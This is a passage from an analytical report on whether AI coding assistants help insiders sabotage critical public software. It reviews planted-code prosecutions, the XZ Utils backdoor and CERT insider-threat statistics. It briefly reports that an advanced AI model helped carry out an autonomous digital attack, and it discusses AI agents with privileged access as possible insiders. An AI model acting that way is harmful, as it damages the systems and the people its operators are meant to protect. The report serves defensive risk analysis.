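# AI coding assistants and insider sabotage of critical public software

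## What insider sabotage is and what AI might change

Insider sabotage is the deliberate use of authorised access to damage an organisation's computer systems, the data they hold or the service they provide. For example, a public agency may pay benefits or salaries through a large, old program. Perhaps a few dozen people are authorised to change the program or its database. One of them, bitter about a dismissal or a lost promotion, might decide to damage it. Ten years ago, that person had to know programming, and that particular program, well enough to do this alone or with a manual. Today the same person very likely has an AI tool that can write code and explain other people's code. Does the tool enable sabotage by people who could not have managed it before? If so, which of the agency's defences still work?

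In this report, an AI coding assistant is any AI system that writes, explains or changes code on request. The term covers both tools that complete a programmer's half-written line and agents, which work through a whole task in many steps and return a finished result.

### Planted functions and plain destruction

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or supplier who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's systems. Former staff are included because their accounts sometimes stay active after they leave. Most insiders can do little to the software itself. A caseworker, for example, can open claim files but cannot alter the program that calculates the payments. Altering it requires privileged access, which means rights beyond an ordinary user's, such as the right to change source code, databases, accounts or logs.

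Some saboteurs with privileged access delete things. Others plant hidden functionality, which is behaviour they deliberately build into software and conceal from its owner. One form is a logic bomb, code that does harm once a condition its author chose is met. Another is a backdoor, a concealed way into a system that bypasses its normal access checks. A logic bomb can go off with nobody present, whereas the harm from a backdoor depends on who later uses it and for what.

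Deleting a database and planting a hidden function in a program require different skills, and organisations detect them differently. Deletion takes the right permissions but little programming. Users soon notice because the service stops, and the agency then has to restore the data quickly and establish who was responsible, mainly from the audit log, a record of who did what on a system and when. Planting a hidden function is harder because the author has to understand the program well enough to add something without breaking it, and the addition has to get past colleagues' scrutiny. The function can then lie dormant for a long time. An agency finds it either by examining changes before they go live or by investigating after it has caused damage.

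If AI tools mainly supply programming skill, they should matter more for planting malicious functions in software than for deleting data. Someone who wants to delete data is more likely to lack a piece of practical knowledge than programming skill. In 2025, US prosecutors charged the Akhter brothers, who were federal contractors, over the deletion of government databases. The prosecutors say one of the brothers sought this kind of knowledge from an AI tool.

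### Which software counts as critical

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, wrote an official US definition of critical software in 2021, after a presidential order on cybersecurity. Software is critical if it has, or directly depends on, a component that does at least one of the following: runs with elevated privileges or manages them; has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources; controls access to data or industrial equipment; performs a function critical to trust; or operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access. Operating systems, password managers and network security tools clearly meet this definition.

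NIST classified software by its technical role, which suits the purpose of securing what the government buys but suits this report less well. A program that calculates pensions might have none of the five attributes, but an error planted in it could leave many people without money. This report therefore uses "critical public software" more broadly to mean software that a public body runs, or that others run for it, whose failure or corruption would harm many people or a basic public function. Official usage already tends toward this broader meaning. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) as dependent on "critical underlying IT systems" to manage benefits and care for millions of veterans and their families.

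### How a change reaches a live system

Software that pays people changes constantly, because a tax threshold moves, the legislature creates a new allowance, or somebody finds a bug. In a well-run agency, a developer writes the change on a separate copy of the source code, the text that programmers read and edit. Someone other than the author then examines the change before the team accepts it, a step called code review. Next, an automated system builds the program, turning the source code and components from outside suppliers into the form that computers run. Some projects also make the build reproducible, so that independent parties can produce identical programs from the same source and check that nothing was added during the build.

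Testers run the new version against cases with known correct answers. A release team then puts it on the live system. Maintenance may go on for decades. Administrators apply fixes, restart failed jobs and sometimes edit the database directly to correct records that the program got wrong.

People at every stage of this route have privileged access. Developers can alter source code, reviewers can approve it, build and release engineers can affect what goes live, and database and system administrators can reach the running service without touching the source code. An administrator who deletes live data bypasses code review, so better review would not prevent this kind of sabotage. The usual way to limit concentrated power is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. This is difficult for small teams because the same two people may write,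 approve and release everything.

Many of these people do not work for the government. Suppliers write and maintain much public software, and their staff need privileged access to do so. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a rough indication of contractors' role, based on the AI systems that US federal agencies list in their annual inventories. Contractors helped develop 72% of the systems in full use for which agencies gave development details. Most entries lacked those details, and the figure covers AI systems rather than payroll or benefits software, but it fits Brookings' broader description of federal procurement as dominated by external contractors. An agency that vets and monitors only its own employees would miss many of the people who can change its software.

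### What a saboteur needs, and what an assistant could supply

Sabotage requires a motive, access, knowledge of the system, coding skill, and a way to avoid notice, at least until the damage is done. An AI assistant affects some of these much more than others.

An insider's motive for sabotage comes from their own life, and their access comes from their employer. An AI assistant working inside a developer's account ordinarily has only that account's permissions, so it does not give a caseworker the access of a database administrator. A better coding tool therefore does not change the risk of sabotage by someone who has neither a grievance nor the necessary permissions.

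AI tools may also let insiders gain faster the familiarity with a system that used to take years in the job. Public bodies run programs that are decades old, badly documented and written in languages that few people still learn, so only a handful of veterans have been able to understand them. Vendors now sell AI tools to overcome this. Bloomberg Government's *AI Coder 'Devin' Aims to Modernize Government Systems* (2026) describes the February 2026 launch of a government product from the startup Cognition, whose agent is meant to move agencies' outdated systems into modern programming languages. A tool that can translate an old program has to handle how the program works, and it can presumably help its user do the same, which is a legitimate and useful service.

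Most insiders with the right to change source code can already program, so a disgruntled senior developer would not need an AI coding assistant to supply that skill. The tools could make more difference to insiders whose access rights exceed their programming ability, such as a system administrator who can configure servers but has never written a large program, or a support contractor with broad database rights. It would be a mistake to assume that this group is either large or small.

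An assistant can partly help an insider avoid notice. It can explain in general how computer systems record activity, but it cannot see safeguards the agency keeps elsewhere, such as a second copy of the audit log held by another team. It also cannot stop a colleague from asking about a change that looks odd. The insider's questions to the assistant may themselves leave a record.

The right measure for each of these is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI tool than with other available help. The comparison matters because insiders already have search engines, manuals, programming forums and colleagues who answer questions without suspecting anything. If a web search would have given the same answer as an assistant in five minutes, the uplift is the five minutes saved.

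An amplifier is something that increases the number of people able to do harm, or the harm each of them can do. An assistant that only makes expert programmers faster might let each of them do more harm, but it doesn't increase the number of people capable of sabotage. That number does grow if an assistant can guide novices through unfamiliar tasks, but how many more incidents follow depends on how many people already had the motive and access and lacked only the skill.

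### Misuse, compromised tools and autonomous systems

This section covers only people's misuse of a working AI assistant, one of three kinds of event that headlines tend to group together. In these cases, the human insider decides to commit the sabotage, has the access and directs the tool.

Outsiders can also compromise the assistant itself, which makes the programmer who installs it a victim. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that in July 2025 an intruder used an access credential with overly broad rights to put malicious code into Amazon's coding assistant, and that Amazon distributed the code to users in an official release, but a syntax error stopped it from running. Defending against this is largely up to the vendor, and an agency's knowledge of its own staff does not help.

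AI systems can also carry out harmful acts with little or no human direction. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for US government work in August 2026, weeks after one of the company's advanced models helped carry out an autonomous digital attack. An agent with privileged access raises many of the same worries as a human insider, and some of the same controls would apply to it. But motive, dismissal and deterrence, which matter so much in cases of human sabotage, have no straightforward counterpart for an AI agent.

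### AI coding tools in government

These concerns are practical because public bodies already give their programmers AI tools. In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports that 2,500 licences were available across central government between November 2024 and February 2025. Staff redeemed more than 1,250 of them, as the government announced in *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, and more than 1,000 people in 50 departments used the tools. The headline saving of 56 minutes per working day, which also appears in the Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025), is self-reported.

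In the British trial, users accepted only 15% of the generated code without edits, which the government took as a sign that engineers were checking the output. That is reassuring about honest mistakes but tells us little about sabotage, since an insider who plants a flaw is also the person doing the editing. The accompanying guidance required developers to understand any code they produced with an assistant and to take responsibility for it as if they had written every line, so a named person remains answerable for each change.

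Adoption has continued since. The service's AI Engineering Lab, advertised in *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026), gives public sector teams technical support and training with coding assistants. In July 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British state pensions and benefits, gave 40 of its engineers an AI coding tool for a five-hour competition, according to DWP Digital's *Engineering Practice Hackathon* (2026). Their task was to improve the induction of new staff, so the event shows that some engineers there are familiar with such tools, but not whether they use them on the payment systems.

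The clearest American figure comes from Charles Worthington, the VA's chief technology officer, who told a House subcommittee under oath in September 2025 that over 2,000 VA staff and contract developers were using an AI coding tool (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In June 2026 another VA official, Richelle Gibson, put the time saved at about eight hours a week per person, prefacing the estimate with "I think" (MeriTalk, 2026). A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 engineers there had been coding with Anthropic's products. When the department dropped Anthropic, they moved to OpenAI's and Google's tools, apparently without trouble, which suggests that their use of AI for coding does not depend on any one vendor.

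The Pentagon started 2026 further behind. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for 'tens of thousands' of users* describes a call for proposals in which officials complained that the department's developers lacked standard, department-wide access to such tools. The officials wanted products, including agents that could carry out multistep work, that could serve tens of thousands of people, and they asked for a built-in way to trace which code an AI had generated. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by April an official was claiming 100,000 agents on the department's GenAI.mil platform, though that number does not separate coding agents from the rest. State governments also use generative AI to write, review and debug code, according to NASCIO (2026), the association of state chief information officers.

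Broader totals are of limited help. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the official federal count as 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, more than double the year before, while Brookings finds 41 agencies and a 69% rise. Both counts include everything from medical imaging to document summaries, and a single entry may cover one team or thousands of programmers. The published figures do not include how many of the people with these tools can also change a system that pays pensions or salaries.

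## Court and official records of code planted by trusted staff

Before AI coding assistants, a few people in trusted jobs planted hidden functionality in software that public bodies owned or relied on, and ended up in court. Their cases show what such sabotage required when a person had to supply all the skill. Official records confirm five cases, at a state gambling regulator, a lottery association, the US Army Reserve, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and Fannie Mae, a mortgage company that operates under a federal charter. A sixth case, at a private manufacturer, is a useful comparison because it is recent and well documented.

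### Two men who rigged games of chance

Ronald Dale Harris worked for 12 years at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, which regulates the state's casinos. He evaluated gaming devices, according to the board's *GCB Excluded Person List*. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement, in *Excluded Individual*, described him as an engineer who specialised in detecting software and devices made for cheating at slot machines. Harris secretly wrote software for the board's equipment that made slot machines pay out rigged jackpots, the Las Vegas Sun reported in *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*.

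Using the tax forms of Harris and three companions, prosecutors could show at least $42,000 in illegal payouts, but they told the judge that nobody knew the real total. Harris's lawyer said his client had made only $15,000. It is unclear when the scheme began, though it seems to have been running before late 1994.

Harris was caught through a separate scheme, not the planted code. He had developed a way to predict the results of some electronic games, and in January 1995 his accomplice, Reid McNeal, hit a $100,000 keno jackpot in Atlantic City. The authorities arrested McNeal at the casino before it paid out, and arrested Harris when he landed in Las Vegas. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*. The judge told him that "the depth of your betrayal was complete" and sentenced him to seven years.

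Eddie Tipton was information security director at the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa-based body that serves state lotteries. He also built the software for the computers that the association sold to lotteries for drawing winning numbers. He added hidden code that made the results of some draws predictable, and passed the numbers to his brother and a friend.

*State of Wisconsin v. Eddie R. Tipton* (2016), the Wisconsin Department of Justice's criminal complaint, gives the fullest account of Tipton's access. He helped deliver three of these computers to Wisconsin in 2004. Lottery staff told investigators that he sometimes had remote access to service them, that he was in the state during a few security audits, and that he helped update the software in late 2007. On 29 December 2007, his friend Robert Rhodes won the state's jackpot, and Wisconsin paid out $783,257.72 after tax. Rhodes,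 who gave his statement under an agreement with prosecutors, said the two men split the money equally. The complaint's claims are allegations, but Tipton later pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to theft by fraud and computer crime, as Colorado's attorney general announced in *Guilty Plea for Stealing Millions from Multi-State Lottery*, published in the Kiowa County Press.

3 News Now reported that seven known winning tickets brought in more than $2.2 million between 2005 and 2011, of which Tipton said he had kept only $351,000. He was caught over a ticket that never paid out. *Lottery scammer Eddie Tipton out on parole* (Kauffman, 2022) recounts that Iowa Lottery officials became suspicious when somebody tried to claim a $16.5 million jackpot anonymously. A trust filed the claim in December 2011 and withdrew it the next month, according to the case summary in Midpage's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*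 (2017). Investigators had shop video of the man who bought the ticket but did not release it until October 2014. A tip then identified Tipton, and prosecutors charged him in January 2015.

An Iowa jury convicted him that year on circumstantial evidence, including his access, his expertise, his voice on the recording and the fact that someone had since wiped the older Iowa machines. Wisconsin had locked its machines in storage after retiring them in autumn 2013, and investigators collected them in September 2015. By January 2016 an outside consultant had found the hidden code and used the original machines to reproduce the winning numbers of December 2007. The consultant also found that the software on the machines differed from the version the association had submitted for outside verification, so the check Wisconsin's lottery relied on had covered a different program.

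In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court threw out Tipton's conviction because the state had spent more than three years on leads it could have followed up much earlier, as Laird (2017) explains in *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*. By then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to a related charge of ongoing criminal conduct, and in August 2017 a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years. Kauffman puts his restitution at $2.2 million, later reduced to about $1.65 million, while the Iowa Legislature's *Lottery Board Meeting* (2017) gives $3.0 million. According to The Gazette, Iowa's parole board approved his release in January 2022, withdrew it in March after a fight in the prison gym, and later released him after more than five years. Tipton has since argued that he pleaded guilty under duress and is innocent.

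### Four people who were losing their position

Harris and Tipton wanted money, and needed their code to stay secret for as long as they used it. In the other four cases, the person was losing a job, a contract or some standing at work, and wanted to cause damage.

Douglas Duchak was a data analyst at a TSA centre in Colorado Springs that checks people with access to sensitive parts of the transport network. He had worked there for a contractor since August 2004, according to eWeek's *Former TSA Contractor Gets Prison for Database Sabotage Attempt*, and he updated the centre's copies of the federal terrorist watch list and of a US Marshals database of warrants. According to the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Douglas James Duchak* (2010), he learned on 15 October 2009 that his job would end on 30 October, and on 22 October he put code meant to cause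 damage on the server with the warrant data. The next day he did the same to the server with the watch list.

Duchak was training his replacement during his notice period, and the replacement found the code, as Washington Technology reported in *Contractor gets prison time for hacking TSA terrorist screening database* (2011). The indictment gives no date for the discovery. Security cameras had recorded Duchak entering the building at around the time someone entered the code. Prosecutors charged him only with attempted damage. He pleaded guilty and received two years in prison. The judge also ordered him to repay the TSA $60,587.07, according to Dark Reading's *TSA Hacker Sentenced To Prison*.

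Rajendrasinh Makwana was a contract engineer at Fannie Mae, where he worked on a network of almost 5,000 servers from 2006. The company dismissed him on 24 October 2008 and told him to hand in his equipment. That day he planted code designed to destroy all the data on the network, including mortgage records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010). A senior engineer found the code five days later, before it had run. Investigators traced it to Makwana through computer logs and his laptop. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to 41 months in prison.

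Mittesh Das's sabotage succeeded, unlike Duchak's and Makwana's. A national Army Reserve system handled pay and personnel matters for nearly 200,000 reservists. In 2012 the contractor in charge of it brought Das in to lead the work because of what prosecutors called his "vast experience with the system". The contract then went to another company, with a handover on 24 November 2014. Das planted a logic bomb in the last days before the handover, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Man Sentenced for Compromising U.S. Army Computer Program*. The indictment dates this to about 21 to 23 November, as Army Times reported in *Contractor charged with damaging Reserve pay software* (2016), so the code was in place for only a few days before it began doing harm.

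Staff found Das's code through ordinary troubleshooting after the system began to malfunction. Cimpanu reports in *Man gets two years in prison for sabotaging US Army servers* that reservists' pay was 17 days late. The US attorney said thousands of reservists were directly affected, well below the number on the system. The Army spent about $2.6 million on labour to remove the code, restore what it had damaged and search the whole system for anything else Das might have left. Accidental faults seldom require such a search, but once an owner knows that a trusted person planted one thing, everything else that person touched is suspect. A jury convicted Das in 2017. He was sentenced to two years in prison and ordered to repay $1.5 million.

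The private case is that of Davis Lu, a software developer since 2007 at an Ohio company that news reports identified as the manufacturer Eaton. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, he began to sabotage the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation cut his responsibilities and access. By early August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people logging in. On 9 September, the day the company put him on leave, another piece of his code locked out users, affecting thousands of people around the world. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years.

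### Skill and discovery in the six cases

| Person and organisation | Job | What the code did | Time before discovery | What exposed it | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, Nevada Gaming Control Board | Evaluated gaming devices | Made slot machines pay rigged jackpots | Unclear | A keno win in a separate scheme | 7 years |
| Tipton, Multi-State Lottery Association | Security director who built the draw software | Made some draws predictable | About 8 years in Wisconsin | An anonymous jackpot claim | Up to 25 years |
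| Makwana, Fannie Mae | Contract server engineer | Would have destroyed company data | 5 days | A senior engineer found it | 41 months |
| Duchak, TSA | Contract data analyst | Would have damaged security databases | Unclear | His replacement found it | 2 years |
| Das, US Army Reserve | Contractor leading the system | Disrupted pay and personnel services | Days | Troubleshooting after faults | 2 years |
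| Lu, private manufacturer | Software developer | Crashed servers and locked out users | At least 5 weeks | System failures | 4 years |

Five of the six had technical jobs that already required the skill they misused. Tipton built the software he rigged, Das led the system he damaged, and Harris's employer paid him to understand how people cheat slot machines. They also knew their targets from long experience. Lu had been with his employer for more than a decade, Das had led the Army system for two years and knew it well before that, and even Makwana, the newest of them, had worked on Fannie Mae's servers for about two years. An AI coding assistant would probably have done little for these five beyond saving them some time.

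It is unclear how well Duchak could program. His job was to load and update data, which gave him access to very sensitive databases but did not necessarily require much programming skill. Of the six, he comes closest to an insider whose access exceeds his programming ability. His attempt failed, but that is weak evidence that he lacked skill, because it failed when a colleague found the code, and Makwana, a specialist, failed in the same way.

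This pattern is limited as evidence about AI because the six cases include only people who planted code. Before assistants existed, lack of skill may have stopped many resentful insiders or hardly any, and the list would be the same either way. The cases therefore cannot show how much difference an assistant would make.

Colleagues found Makwana's and Duchak's code before it did serious harm. It is not clear whether they were looking for it, but both finds came while the saboteur was leaving and other people were taking over the work. Das's and Lu's code was discovered because it caused failures that users could not miss. Harris and Tipton were each caught over a prize far larger than his earlier winnings. An assistant might have helped either man write his program faster, but someone would still have had to claim the jackpot.

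No prosecutor credited code review with any of the six discoveries. However, court records will tend to omit cases where review worked, because a suspicious change that a reviewer rejects may cause no damage and perhaps lead to no prosecution. It is also not known whether most of these employers required a second person to examine changes. Where checks did exist, the offender was sometimes part of them. Harris inspected machines for the regulator, and Tipton was in charge of security at the organisation that supplied the machines. Separation of duties is meant to solve this problem, since a check does not protect against the person who runs it.

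Activity records helped more in identifying the culprit than in finding the code. At Fannie Mae, an engineer found the code first, and the logs then led investigators to Makwana. At the TSA, camera footage and entry data showed that Duchak was in the building. In Tipton's case, the decisive evidence was a shop's video and three old computers that Wisconsin had kept. An agency that keeps good logs but has nobody watching for signs of sabotage may therefore have the evidence to convict a saboteur but little chance of stopping one.

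### XZ Utils: an insider by patience

The best-known recent case of planted code involved XZ Utils, a free set of data compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, which a great many government servers run. For years one volunteer mostly maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes, and over the next two years gained enough trust to become a co-maintainer with the right to publish new releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version that contained a backdoor.

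Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, found it about five weeks later. While testing something else, he noticed that remote logins to his machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported it on a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions, which had mostly reached test editions but not yet the stable ones that organisations rely on. This account comes from the project's public history and engineers' analysis of the code, not from a trial.

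Jia Tan, who may have been several people, had no employer to grant access and had to earn it through more than two years of competent work. The backdoor also took a high level of skill. Nobody in the other six cases put in comparable effort, because their jobs had already given them access. Jia Tan was an insider to XZ Utils but a stranger to every public agency that used it, so vetting or monitoring an agency's own staff and contractors would not have helped.

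The discovery took both luck and skill. Many people could have noticed a half-second delay, but few would have cared, and fewer still could have traced it to its cause. The source code was public, but no one who read it had raised the alarm earlier.

### How far single cases can be trusted

The Tipton case shows that hidden code can sit for years in a public system that outsiders have checked, while the Makwana case shows that a colleague can find planted code within five days. Neither shows what usually happens, so it would be a mistake to treat the average of the "time before discovery" column as typical.

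These cases also don't show how common such sabotage is. They span roughly a quarter of a century and come from one country, and each is known because somebody found the code, traced it to a person and thought it worth prosecuting. An employer who finds planted code early may prefer to dismiss its author quietly. Cases also reach court more easily when the damage is obvious, as it was for the Army Reserve, so the sample leans towards angry people who wanted the damage noticed and probably under-represents patient people who wanted their code to stay hidden.

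These records leave out cases that nobody discovered, and Tipton's was nearly one of them. Wisconsin retired its three machines in 2013 with his code still inside and, as far as the complaint shows, without suspecting anything. A claim on a ticket in another state led investigators back to the machines. If Tipton and his friends had not pursued that jackpot, they might well have been scrapped, and Wisconsin would have had no reason to doubt that its draws were random.

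## What collections of cases show about skill and detection

Most of the public figures on what insider sabotage usually looks like come from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US government. CERT began a joint project with the US Secret Service in the early 2000s and kept collecting insider cases for years afterwards.

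The project's main report on sabotage is still the most detailed. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents in US critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002, drawn from news databases, court databases and Secret Service files. They worked backwards from the damage in each case, using investigation files, court records and interviews to try to answer several hundred questions about the person, the employer and the act. Each percentage they report covers only the cases where they had an answer, 49 at most, so a single case moves it by two points or more.

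The researchers counted an incident only if the insider mainly wanted to damage the organisation or harm a particular person. They excluded people who mainly wanted money, which would rule out both Harris and Tipton. About 63% of the organisations were in information and telecommunications, and only 16% (eight of the 49) were government bodies. The study is therefore mostly about angry staff at private technology firms 25 years ago.

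### Technical people using simple methods

Most of these saboteurs (86%) had technical jobs. System administrators made up 38% of the total, programmers 21%, and engineers and IT specialists 14% each. Yet 61% of the insiders used only relatively unsophisticated methods, such as ordinary user commands. The other 39% used at least one method that was more sophisticated, a category that includes planted code but is much wider.

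Most of the insiders in the study probably had more skill than they used, so an AI coding assistant would have added little. But some may have picked a simple method because they couldn't write anything better, and they might choose differently today. The study does not separate the two groups.

Access seems to have mattered more than programming. When hired, 90% of the insiders were given administrator or other privileged access, but only 43% still had authorised access at the time of the sabotage. Most of the rest no longer worked there. In 26% of cases the employer had never switched off the person's access, and in 31% the person got in even though the employer had switched it off.

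The project's later report on government, U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* (2008), has very different findings. It covers 36 incidents at federal, state and local bodies over the same years, of which 21 were fraud and 12 involved sabotage. Of the 38 insiders, 58% were clerks, typists, bookkeepers and other support staff, and only 26% had technical jobs. About five of the incidents (14%) involved a malicious script or program.

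| | Keeney and colleagues: sabotage, all sectors | U.S. Secret Service and CERT: all insider crime, government |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 49 | 36 |
| Insiders in technical jobs | 86% | 26% |
| Insiders with authorised access at the time | 43% | 85% |
| Simple methods or ordinary user commands only | 61% | 80% |
| Discovered through an irregularity | 63% | 56% |
| Discovered through a system failure | 42% | 15% |
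| System logs helped identify the person | 70% | 82% |
| Concerning behaviour beforehand | 80% | 43% |

The gap in technical skill mostly reflects the kind of crime, so it doesn't show that government saboteurs are less technical than others. *Insider Threats in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Trzeciak and Costa, 2014) describes the typical saboteur as a former employee who held a technical job and no longer has authorised access, and the typical fraudster as a current, non-technical employee who still has it. The U.S. Secret Service's *Insider Threat Study* page likewise describes most of the insiders in one of the project's reports, apparently the one on banks, as having minimal technical skills.

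Both studies also drew on the same pool of about 150 incidents, and the eight government cases in the sabotage report are probably among the 12 in the government report, so agreement between the two adds little independent support. Twelve incidents are also weak evidence for any claim about sabotage in government.

### How rare planted code is

Articles on software security sometimes state that planted code accounts for under 5% of insider attacks. Java Code Geeks' *Backdoors, Sabotage or Just Plain Stupidity*, for example, credits the figure to CERT without giving an exact source.

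The closest match is a short CERT report in *Spotlight On* by Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008), who reviewed more than 200 insider cases. In 15 of them, or about 7%, the insider used programming of some kind. In nine of those 15, the insider inserted malicious code meant to cause harm. Those nine are just under 4.5% of all the cases, so the claim holds if it refers to them.

An update by Collins, Cappelli and colleagues (2013) in *Spotlight On* found programming in 49 of more than 700 cases, again about 7%. The match with the 49 incidents of 2005 is a coincidence. The 2013 count includes the use of ready-made hacking tools, so it doesn't measure how many cases involved planted code. Five of the 49 cases were in government.

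The 5% figure is a share of all insider crime, most of which is fraud or theft. Trzeciak and Costa give CERT's case counts for 2014, which include 159 cases of sabotage and 301 of fraud. Sabotage made up 19% of the whole collection, or 23% excluding espionage. If planted code was about 4.5% of all cases and nearly all of it was sabotage, it featured in roughly a fifth to a quarter of sabotage cases. This estimate is rough because it combines a share from 2008 with totals from 2014, but it suggests that planted code is a substantial part of insider sabotage even though it is a small part of insider crime overall.

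Only two of the 15 people in the 2008 count were programmers by job. Five were system administrators, and the others included technical managers, consultants, students, a computer technician and a salesman. This appears to be good evidence that non-programmers could do such things long before AI, and Cappelli and colleagues conclude that insiders can create malicious code even if developing software is not part of their job.

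Job titles are a poor guide to ability, though. At least one of the consultants had come in to develop software, at least one of the students was studying computer science, and many system administrators write small programs as part of their work. In at least two of the 15 cases the insider used a program that somebody else had written, so a person who lacked the skill to write one could sometimes do without it. That reduces how much an assistant could help. But one administrator's code failed at first because of a programming error that an assistant might well have caught, and a colleague found the code before it did any harm.

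### How the sabotage came to light

In the 2005 study, somebody noticed an irregularity in 63% of incidents and a system failed in 42%; some incidents involved both. People outside the security staff detected 71% of the incidents, and customers helped detect 24%. So in most cases, the organisation learned of the sabotage because something had visibly gone wrong.

Logs later helped identify the person in 70% of cases, and three quarters of the identifications relied on manual work alone. Collins and colleagues found much the same in their 49 programming cases, where detection most often came from other employees and investigators mostly used logs to work out the extent of the damage. The Makwana case fits this pattern.

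An AI assistant does not obviously make sabotage harder to discover once it causes a visible failure. If a payroll run fails, thousands of people notice, whether or not an AI helped write the code. But by then the harm has been done, and an agency that runs critical public software would want to find the sabotage sooner.

Warning signs might help detect insiders. In the 2005 study, 80% of the insiders had behaved in a way that worried someone before the incident, nearly always at work. A specific event, most often dismissal, triggered 92% of the incidents, and in 31% another person knew something about what the insider was planning or doing. These signs come from a person's grievance and conduct, so they should be equally visible whether or not the insider uses AI.

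In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) used the 30 sabotage cases with the fullest files to model how such cases develop. In a typical case, an employee expects something, such as a bonus or a degree of freedom at work, and the employer does not provide it. The employee's behaviour gets worse, the employer imposes sanctions, and the sanctions can deepen the grievance. Of the insiders in these cases, 97% had drawn attention for concerning behaviour, 87% had taken technical steps beforehand that the organisation missed, and 93% had exploited weak access controls.

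The 30 cases are a subset of the 49, so these higher figures are not a second confirmation. Cases with full files are also likely to record more warning signs because investigators asked more questions. Moore and colleagues caution that nobody can generalise from the comparison with confidence, and say they learned far more about what organisations should avoid than about what they should do.

A bigger problem is that neither study has a comparison group. The worrying behaviour included lateness, arguments with colleagues and poor performance, which are also common among people who would never damage anything. The studies found such signs in 80% of saboteurs, but that doesn't tell us what share of people who show them become saboteurs, which is surely tiny. The signs were also less common in government, where 43% of insiders had behaved worryingly and, in 79% of cases, nothing suggested that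 others saw the person as disgruntled. Most of those insiders were committing fraud, and people who are secretly making money have little reason to start arguments.

### Missing review and weak change control

CERT also examined which weaknesses in software development insiders had exploited. Trzeciak and Costa's 2014 list includes a lack of code review, which made it easier for insiders to add hidden functionality, and weak control over changes, which let unauthorised code reach live systems. Costa (2022) names both again in *Insider Threats in the Software Development Lifecycle*.

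The three lists are closer to one finding repeated than to a finding confirmed over the years. Much of the 2022 list repeats, almost word for word, the slides *Insider Threats in the SDLC* (software development life cycle) by Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak (2006). The weaknesses come from real cases, and CERT evidently still thought them relevant in 2022. But none of the three lists includes counts, so they cannot show how common each weakness was or whether it has become rarer.

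The 2008 report on programming cases concluded that in all 15, the organisation might have detected the insider's changes in time if it had had controls to catch unauthorised modifications. Some of the organisations had tools that recorded changes, but either the tools let people release software without a second person's approval or nobody checked the records. The researchers reached their conclusion about detection in hindsight, when they already knew what to look for.

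Dawn Cappelli, who worked on most of these reports, told Dark Reading (2013) that insider attacks on source code usually happen in the maintenance phase. She said whole teams look at new software, but stable software gets little attention. This applies directly to public bodies' long-lived benefits and payroll programs.

If nobody reviews changes, an insider needs no skill at getting them past a reviewer, so an AI assistant can't help with that. An organisation without review was already exposed before AI. Better tools matter more where an insider has to get changes through review.

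### Figures from 2025 and 2026

The recent figures mostly measure cost, frequency or willingness, and none updates the 2005 percentages on skill and detection. Carrier Management (2026) cites the Ponemon Institute's average annual cost of $19.5 million per organisation for insider incidents and IBM's average of $4.92 million for a single malicious incident. Forrester's *Insider Incidents Can Happen To Anyone* describes a 2025 survey in which internal incidents caused 22% of data breaches, and nearly half of those were malicious. Data breaches usually involve theft or exposure, so the survey has little bearing on sabotage.

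A count of posts on the dark web, the hidden sites where criminals trade, bears on motive. The security company Flashpoint found about 34 posts a day there about insider threats between July 2025 and July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats*. Three quarters came from insiders offering to sell access. Flashpoint sells security services, and some of the sellers may be frauds. Still, such a market could connect insiders who have access with people who have skill, a way around the skill barrier that predates AI.

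The nearest thing to a successor may be the analyst Michael Robinson's 14-month study of more than 1,000 legal cases, described in an automated summary in OffSeq's *Inside the Data on Insider Threats*. According to the summary, many cases were missed because detection systems look for signs of outsiders. If Robinson recorded each insider's job, what they did and how they were caught, his collection could be used to test the older patterns properly.

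Prosecutions such as Lu's broadly fit those patterns. Townsend (2026), in *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*, reports a 32-month sentence for a former infrastructure engineer who openly disrupted his employer's network and demanded 20 bitcoin. Like Lu, he had a technical job, though the 2005 study might have excluded him because he demanded money. Two cases are too few to confirm the 86% or 61% figure, and it is unknown whether either is still about right.

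### The cases that never enter the files

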